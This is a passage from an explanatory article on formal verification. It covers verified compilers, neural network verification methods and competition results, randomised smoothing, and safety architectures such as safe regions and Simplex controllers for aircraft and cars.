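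A proof that the kernel correctly implements its logic could have ruled out the July bug, which de Moura attributes to the implementation and not to Lean's underlying theory. The verified checkers for SAT solvers show that such a proof is possible for a simpler logic. But somebody would have to check the proof about the kernel with another checker, and a proof about the kernel's source code would not have excluded the overflowing counter or the errors in GMP. A consistent logic of this strength also can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so people would still have to assume its consistency or prove it in a stronger logic.

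### Comparison with unverified code

Csmith allows the fairest comparison, because Yang and colleagues ran it on every compiler they tested. They found bugs in the middle end, the stage that optimises the program, in every compiler except CompCert, which has a proof for that stage. Partly in response to bugs in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proof to some of the conversions involved. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time on CompCert, Csmith could not find any program that the development version translated wrongly.

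Part of the difference may come from size, since CompCert is smaller than GCC or LLVM and optimises less. Testing also improved the unverified compilers. The rate at which LLVM mistranslated random programs fell from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, while its developers were fixing the bugs that Csmith found. But Csmith didn't generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or strings, so this low rate is weak evidence about programs that use them. CompCert's theorem applies to every program that reaches the verified stages.

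Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol errors in the verified systems they studied and found none, whereas even mature unverified systems had many. The comparison is uneven because the verified systems were research prototypes and the errors in the unverified ones were already known. The result also depends on how errors are classified. The Verdi function that exhausted the stack was verified code, but the researchers attributed the crash to the runtime because the proof didn't cover memory use, though that distinction may not matter to an operator whose servers have all gone down.

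The 106 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip are weaker evidence for the value of proof than they seem. Lean is memory-safe, so even a Lean program without any theorems should have very few memory errors, and the tester didn't run the same fuzzers on a comparable unverified Lean program. The theorem adds a guarantee that decompression restores the original data, which a search for crashes doesn't test.

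These studies found far fewer errors in verified code than in comparable unverified code, and most of the errors that remained were in small, identifiable places. In the three distributed systems, the faulty connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes them practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that ignored the verified code and could still detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no bugs in its connecting layer. However, its specification did not cover repeated requests, an omission people found only by asking what else the program was supposed to do.

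## What can be proved about a neural network

Training sets the numbers in a neural network, and the finished network is a formula that anyone who has the file can read in full. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron computes one of these sums and applies the function to it. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

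A network of fixed size always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't apply to it. A network that recognises cats is still hard to verify because its ReLUs create a huge number of cases. There is also no obvious statement to prove, since nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the photos that show a cat.

### Properties that people can state

Local robustness is a property that doesn't mention cats. A classifier f gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose it assigns a photo x to class c. It is locally robust at x, within distance ε, if small changes never alter that decision:

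```
for every x' with |x'_i - x_i| <= ε for each i,
and for every class j other than c:

    f_c(x') > f_j(x')
```

Here x_i is one colour value of one pixel. A common choice for ε is 2/255, which is two steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so a verifier can't try every permitted combination of changes.

Local robustness doesn't require the decision to be right. A network that answers "dog" for every photo is robust everywhere. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

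Sometimes people know enough about the task to state more. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe several such properties:

- Output bounds. A database can use a network to guess where a record lies in a sorted file. If the guess is provably never off by more than 100 places, the database only has to search that far in each direction.
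- Monotonicity. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. If a sensor reading indicates more wear, the estimate shouldn't go up.
- Conditional rules. If the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimated life must lie in a certain range too.

Monotonicity, like secrecy in ordinary programs, is a property of pairs of runs. A verifier can check it by analysing two copies of the network at once, with a condition that links their inputs.

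### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and this output:

```
y = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1)
```

To prove that y never exceeds 1, a verifier can start with bound propagation, which computes a range for each quantity, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two differences are opposites and can't both be positive. Astrée's false alarms about flight software came from the same kind of information loss.

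Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x1 ≥ x2, the first ReLU gives x1 − x2, which is at most 1, and the second gives 0, so y ≤ 1. If x1 < x2, the roles are reversed and again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

The verifier could split the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four smaller squares, and interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1 on each. This works well for networks with few inputs, but for images, which have thousands, tools usually split neurons.

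Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never lies above the straight line (z + 1)/2. If z stands for x1 − x2, the sum of the two ReLUs is at most (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the z terms cancel. Linear bounds therefore prove the property without a split. Zonotopes, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents as an efficient extension of interval arithmetic, also track relationships between quantities.

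Linear bounds aren't always enough to prove a true property. The property y ≤ x1 + x2 also holds, because the difference between two non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum. When both inputs are 0, this requires y ≤ 0, but the linear bounds only show that y ≤ 1. Splitting into two cases proves the property. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = x1 − x2, which is at most x1 + x2, and the other case is similar.

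In each case, the verifier may prove the property, find an input that violates it, or split again. Once it has fixed every ReLU as "on" or "off", the network is linear, and standard methods can settle that case exactly. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is therefore sound and complete, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

### Why the cases can multiply

Each ReLU that can be on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because the bounds show that many ReLUs can't switch within the region of interest and many cases are settled after a few splits. In *Out of the Shadows* (2025), a verifier needed 1,611 cases on average for networks with 300 neurons, and 133,438 at most. A method that repeatedly narrows down where a violation could lie reduced the average to 652 and the maximum to 36,134.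 The average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, but the longest run fell from 32.5 seconds to 15.1.

Verifiers use heuristics to decide what to split next. As in a SAT solver, a bad choice wastes time but doesn't make a proof wrong.

No known method is fast on every network, because a network can encode any problem for a SAT solver. Suppose each input is 0 for false or 1 for true. The clause "a or b or not c" then becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output adds up one such term per clause, so it is 0 exactly when every clause is true. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the network needs a second output that adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a. That expression is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Both outputs can be 0 at once exactly when the SAT problem has a solution.

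Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes 100 networks built from random SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, which shows that many networks of this kind can be verified in practice despite the theorem.

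### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Earlier SMT-based verifiers treated each ReLU as a choice between two cases, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains how quickly the number of combinations to explore grew. Reluplex postpones these choices by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It first allows a ReLU's input and output to disagree, for example an input of 3 with an output of 0. It then repairs these disagreements, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many ReLUs never need splitting. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods.

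Its main test was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the advice the system can give: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

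Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Another limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. These properties cover whole regions of possible encounters rather than small changes to one recorded encounter. They concern only the network's advice, so proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

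Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original verification took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in 47. The best general-purpose tool, α,β-CROWN, needed less than three seconds for most questions.

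### What the best tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs all the tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results list 13 tools.

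α,β-CROWN won. It combines linear bounds, which it tunes to be as tight as possible, with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In second place, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

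| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Local robustness | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
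| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Local robustness | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The 94% depends on which questions were included, so it isn't an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on other networks. Almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence filters, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those. Without them, its share falls to 91%. But the organisers of several image benchmarks had removed questions that a simple method could answer, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

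The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a proof about a huge network can be easy if it covers a small enough region of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but failed on 77 of the 200 questions about transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so few neurons can switch on or off.

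Training has a large effect too. Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained to keep their bounds tight. One of them classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, a network trained for that distance classified 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified. Across all six networks, 5% of the questions were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the first network classified more images correctly (85.4%), but fewer were certified (60.3%), and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

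Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified, because standard implementations of bound propagation must hold all of a network's weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods used to train large models to split the weights and coefficients across several GPUs. This allows larger networks, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

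### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, such as multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. They classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verification questions allowed changes to the image of only 1/255.

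A tool called ACT returned proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, while the next best tool proved 123. This isn't yet good evidence of a breakthrough, because the organisers had removed most questions with known counterexamples. A faulty verifier that always answered "proved" would probably have done just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

Language models add a further problem because their input is text, which consists of tokens (words or parts of words). A token can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 2/255. A verifier could check every possible text up to some length, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with the length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10^37 possible texts of eight tokens.

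Another approach works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the embeddings of a word and its synonyms and draw the smallest convex region around them. With one region per word, a single proof covers every combination of synonyms. The regions also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so a proof can fail even if the model handles every real sentence correctly.

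Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to examine simplified networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model. Researchers train these networks to understand what the layer does. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff proved an upper limit on how far the imitation could differ from the original within a region of values. Special training reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. But the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they built each layer's region from the values that sample inputs produced there, without proving that the earlier layers can't produce values outside it. The results for separate layers therefore don't combine into a theorem about the whole model.

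*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, from end to end. The method checks whether the model's next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. It estimates how much the output can vary and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a distance of 0.002, but tests exposed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, the tests found no false certificates, but the certified share fell to 40%. These results are useful evidence about the model but not a sound proof, because the safety factor was chosen based on tests.

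*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead replaces one mechanism, which handles quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, with a short program and proves several properties of it for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this doesn't verify the original GPT-2. As of late 2026, none of these projects had produced a sound proof of robustness for a complete, unmodified language model, even one as old and small as GPT-2. Bounds on a model's average performance are a separate kind of result.

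### Adding random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for large networks without analysing their neurons. It builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To classify a photo x, g considers many copies of x with random noise added and picks the class that f is most likely to give. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines it as follows, for noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ:

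```
g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c
```

Moving x a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the probabilities can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far x can move before the most likely class could change. If that class has probability p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer everywhere within this distance:

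```
R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so the guarantee holds up to a distance of about σ.

The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it from a sample. Suppose f labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat". If the true p were below 0.9931, the chance of this result would be less than 1 in 1,000. The program can therefore use p = 0.9931, which gives a distance of about 2.46σ, with a risk of a false certificate of at most 1 in 1,000. More samples can lower this risk but not eliminate it.

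Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. A limit of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by 127 of 255 steps, but if all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photo change equally, each can change by only a third of a step. They reported that no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible on ImageNet at the time.

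The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network f, and each answer from g requires running f many times. With normally distributed noise, the method certifies only ball-shaped regions, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), which describes other kinds of noise for other shapes.

### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Most of these proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running it rounds after every operation. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 100,000,001 needs more digits than the format can hold. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. A network adds thousands of products in each layer, and different processors and software libraries may add them in different orders.

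A proof about a neural network can fail when the network runs because, as in the binary search example, the proof assumes ideal numbers and the computer uses different ones. If a verifier proves that the score for "cat" always exceeds the score for "dog" by at least 0.0000001, rounding could still reverse the order. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

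Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding either accurately or conservatively. A conservative verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and also allows for rounding in the network. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, offers soundness under rounding on ordinary processors, but not in the GPU mode that handles large networks.

The competition's organisers also changed their rules for counterexamples in 2026. Previously, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. Now the input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer doesn't count against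 tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' run also rounds, so the answer in some borderline cases depends on the software.

Ordinary bugs were more common in these verifiers than would be acceptable in a proof assistant. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum had 58. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, in a benchmark built with counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find.

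Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool reports a proof, users usually have to trust the tool, because the competition doesn't require certificates like those SAT solvers produce. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Are small changes worth ruling out?

Many people object that changing each pixel by 2/255 isn't the danger that matters. A self-driving car is more likely to meet a stop sign covered in snow, and a photo of that sign differs from a photo of a clean one by far more than any ε in the competition. An attacker would probably use a sticker. A proof about one photo also doesn't cover the photos the camera takes later.

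The objection is right about what these proofs cover, but robustness, unlike most other properties, lets us identify definite errors without defining a stop sign. If two photos look identical to people, they have the same correct label, whatever it is, so a network that gives them different labels must be wrong about at least one.

Researchers have tried to cover more realistic changes in the same way. One of the competition's benchmarks covers changes caused by moving a camera in a room, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the proof covers every image it can generate within a certain range. Those proofs are relevant only if the second network's images resemble real handwriting.

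The sentence filters in the competition recognise, for example, when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew a box around their embeddings. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. A violation is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so unlike a changed label for an unchanged photo, it isn't necessarily an error. A proof covers only the box, and someone may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

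The ACAS Xu properties deal more directly with the dangers people care about. The networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could describe a dangerous encounter as ranges of those inputs and state which advice would be wrong. Nobody knows how to describe a snow-covered stop sign this way for an image network whose input is 150,528 colour values.

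## Systems with a learned component

A car that contains a neural network also has sensors, brakes and ordinary code, and it drives among people who do unexpected things. Proving that the network is locally robust therefore doesn't prove that the car won't hit someone. But engineers can often state what the whole car must do, for example that it must never hit anyone, even when they can't state what the network must compute.

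### From written rules to a trained network

In early 2024 Tesla began giving customers a new version of its driver-assistance software. By Tesla's count, "a single end-to-end neural network" replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024). Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla stopped using the remaining hand-written driving commands at the end of September 2024.

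The older software already used a neural network for vision, while programmers had written the code that decided how to drive. One of its rules might have looked like this invented one:

```
if a pedestrian is on the crossing, and the car can still stop:
    brake
```

One could prove that the braking code stops the car whenever the vision network reports a pedestrian on the crossing. The proof would assume that the report is correct, which nobody could prove because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Such a specification would have to include a child in a costume and a man half hidden by a van, but exclude a poster of either. This gap in the specification was still confined to the vision network, and the braking rules had a contract that people could read.

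An end-to-end network takes in camera images and puts out driving commands. It has no agreed intermediate list of pedestrians for a contract to mention, so a rule about pedestrians has to be written in terms of pixels. If the car brakes too late at crossings, engineers have no line of code to correct, so they retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so any theorem about the old network's behaviour has to be proved again for the new one.

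Some proofs are easier for a learned component. A network repeats the same few operations, so proving that it never divides by zero is simpler than proving this for 300,000 lines of C++. But that proof would give almost no assurance that a vehicle will avoid pedestrians.

Tesla had a reason to accept the loss. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argues in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that the network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. One such judgment is probably how long to wait for someone who hesitates at the kerb, and programmers would struggle to write a good rule for it. A learned component helps most with the parts of driving that are hardest to specify.

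### A safe region proved from physics

Developers can state the property in terms of positions and speeds instead of pixels. They use the laws of motion to prove which actions are safe in each situation, then compare the controller's choices with the actions proved safe. The best-documented example is ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of possible collisions and advises them to climb or descend. Researchers tested Reluplex on its counterpart for unmanned aircraft.

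ACAS X's advice comes from a huge table of scores. An optimisation program computed the table from estimates of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, choosing scores that make collisions unlikely without alarming pilots too often. The table isn't a neural network, but it is just as hard to review because it has no rules that an engineer could read.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) defines a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For each piece of advice ACAS X can give a pilot, the paper describes a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice will avoid a near collision.

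In a simplified case, two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight towards each other, and the distance between them shrinks by 1,000 feet per second. One pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second, and reacts at once with an upward acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches its climbing speed after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet of the required 100. The advice is therefore safe if the other aircraft is still more than 500 feet away after 5.5 seconds, which means the two aircraft must be at least about 6,000 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

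Jeannin and colleagues did this with formulas that cover all speeds and heights, and proved the result in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. In each cycle of their model, the system either keeps its current advice or issues new advice whose safe region contains the present situation, and then both aircraft move. The theorem is that if the encounter starts in a safe region, no near collision ever happens. It doesn't depend on how the system chooses among the safe advice, just as the theorem that A* returns a real path doesn't depend on the heuristic. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort behind the proof at hundreds of hours and presents a way to derive the explicit formulas automatically.

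The researchers then compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points, leaving out one recently added kind of advice. This was feasible because each comparison is a short calculation. The theorem already covers everything that can happen afterwards, so the program doesn't have to simulate flights.

With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice was outside its safe region although other advice would have been safe. The other 97.7% includes points where no advice could help, such as when two aircraft are already too close to turn away, so the table was not safe at all of them. This probably explains why a pilot who reacts immediately produces slightly more counterexamples (2.4%). A faster pilot can escape from more situations, so bad advice counts as a counterexample more often.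 The grid also has more points where the danger is greater, so the percentage of points that are counterexamples is not the percentage of encounters that go wrong.

In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, was descending at the same rate. Had both continued, they would have reached the same height after 12 seconds and been about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they met horizontally 10 seconds later. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would have levelled off after gaining another 155 feet, and the other aircraft would have descended to within 67 feet of that height as the two met. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers of ACAS X set about improving.

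Many of the counterexamples would not have ended in a near collision, because ACAS X can change its advice every second, while the model assumed that the pilot follows the same advice forever. The theorem also assumes that both aircraft fly straight except for the climb or descent, and that the system has their exact positions and speeds. The comparison left out situations between grid points and corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Later work removed some of these limits. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* accounts for later changes of advice, and Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) allow the other aircraft to manoeuvre.

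### Networks inside the safe region

A neural network can store a strategy like this in far less space than a table, but it has no list of grid points to go through. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine the proof from physics with the tools that verify single networks. Their theorem has this form:

```
1. Any controller that takes only permitted actions keeps the
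   system safe for ever, and within a set of states I.
2. In every state in I, the network's action is permitted.
-------------------------------------------------------------
The system with this network is safe for ever.
```

A theorem prover proves line 1, which doesn't involve the network, and a network verifier proves line 2, which doesn't involve motion or time. For example, a car following another might be permitted to brake fully at any time, but to brake more gently or accelerate only when the gap is large enough. The network can choose among the permitted actions to improve comfort or save fuel.

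A safe gap depends on the square of the speed, but the usual network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines, run an ordinary verifier, and check any violation it finds against the exact formula. They also group the cases so that the verifier doesn't examine the same inputs repeatedly. For the aircraft networks, a naive expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion separate questions, but their method needed about 19,000.

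Prototype networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 neurons, were tested against the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. The previous advice determines which network is used. In tests where the other aircraft flew level, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" each passed in about 20 minutes, and the other six failed. In one failure, the pilot had been told to climb, and the network then advised a descent that led to a near collision six seconds later.

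For each failed network, the tool took about 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list every region of inputs that contains a violation. The lists ranged from 5,259 to 49,428 regions. Developers can use these lists to retrain the network or to decide where something else should take over. The two successful proofs don't cover the "clear of conflict" message, and even these two networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

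The method gives the strongest kind of result in this section, a guarantee without a time limit for a particular trained network. But the network's inputs are a few physical quantities, and the largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified this way had 270 neurons. A network that drives from camera images is far larger, and line 2 would need a formula describing which images can occur when a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead.

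### A simple controller that can take over

If a network is too large to verify in advance, a small program can check each of its actions just before the system carries it out. In 1998, Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described such a design, called the Simplex architecture, as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. It has a complex, untrusted controller, a simple, verified one, and a switch between them. In shielding, a closely related idea, the checker corrects individual unsafe actions.

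The guarantee rests on a set R of recoverable states. Suppose that:

- every state in R is safe
- from any state in R, the simple controller keeps the system in R
- the switch lets the complex controller act only if its action will keep the system in R until the next check

Then a system that starts in R stays in R forever, so it stays safe. The invariant is that the system is in R at every check. The proof does not depend on the complex controller, which could be a network with billions of weights or a random-number generator.

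For example, a car driving towards a wall at speed v that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, so R contains the states in which the wall is farther away than that. The switch checks every 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s and 11.5 m from the wall, a network proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car would be travelling at 10.2 m/s with 10.49 m left and would need 10.40 m to stop, so the switch allows it. If the network then proposes the same acceleration again, the car would end up 9.46 m from the wall and need 10.82 m to stop, so the switch rejects the proposal and the simple controller brakes instead. The car stops about 9 cm from the wall.

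As in the earlier braking example, a sensor error can still cause a crash. If the sensor overestimates the distance by half a metre, the switch makes the same decisions and the car hits the wall at about 2 m/s. If the distance comes from the same camera network that drives the car, a lorry that the network fails to detect is also missing from the switch's calculation, and the switch lets the car accelerate. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) proves in Lean that a filter of this kind, for an emergency braking system, brakes whenever the measured distance is too small, which is the most that a theorem about the filter alone can establish.

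The simple controller also needs a safe state it can reach. A car facing a wall can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. When two aircraft are already too close, there is no safe advice left to switch to, so those states lie outside R and the theorem doesn't apply to them. R is also small if it has to allow for every nearby driver swerving at any moment, because hardly any state on a busy road is then recoverable. The simple controller would be in control most of the time, making the car safe by the theorem but too impractical for anyone to want.

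Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar check for ACAS X, which would compare each final piece of advice with the safe regions and replace it if necessary. Teuber and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a tool that derives the check from the proved model, so programmers don't have to translate the mathematics into code by hand. A separate assumption is that the real aircraft or car moves as the model predicts.

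### Test results as evidence for a contract

Both of these methods need accurate distances, which in many systems must come from a learned component. Its contract might be that the estimated distance is wrong by at most half a metre. Nobody can prove this for a camera used outdoors, but testing can provide evidence in the form of a statistical bound.

Suppose engineers test the network on 3,000 camera images, chosen independently at random, and it never violates its contract. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is just under 5% at p = 0.1%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network fails on at most about 0.1% of images. For n tests without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

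A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean 36 failures an hour. A perfect score on 3,000 frames can't exclude that rate. To exclude an average of more than one failure an hour, the engineers would need about 108,000 independent frames without a failure. To exclude an average of more than one every million hours, they would need about 108 billion.

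The frames must be independent, but neighbouring video frames are almost identical. At 10 frames a second, 3,000 frames is five minutes of video, and five minutes on one sunny street is closer to a single test than to 3,000. The frames also have to come from the same mixture of conditions as later use. If the tests took place in summer, the 0.1% figure doesn't apply to snow, however many frames there were. Random tests can also miss failures. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, yet their verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space. The failures needed unlikely gusts, which random tests seldom produce.

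The way a component's failures are distributed may matter more than how often it fails. In a 2023 case study, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues examined this using TaxiNet, an experimental network that uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate, measured on labelled images, so they did not have to define what a centre line looks like in pixels. A probabilistic model checker can then analyse the aircraft, its controller and the table together, and calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

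Such a calculation can go wrong if it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the network is wrong 5% of the time and the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three wrong estimates in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that any three given estimates are all wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But low sun can dazzle a camera for several seconds, so that one wrong estimate makes the next two likely to be wrong as well. The chance could then be close to 1 in 20, even though the table of error rates is the same.

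### Combining proofs with tests

ScenicProver, a tool by Vin and colleagues, is designed to combine these kinds of evidence. Each component has a contract, which can be supported by a Lean proof, simulated tests, or a declared assumption. From this evidence, the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification, and it records which evidence supports which claim. The bound is conservative. If the brakes might break their contract in 1% of cases and the distance estimate in 4%, the tool allows for failure in 5%.

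The braking system has three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera stands for a learned component and has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

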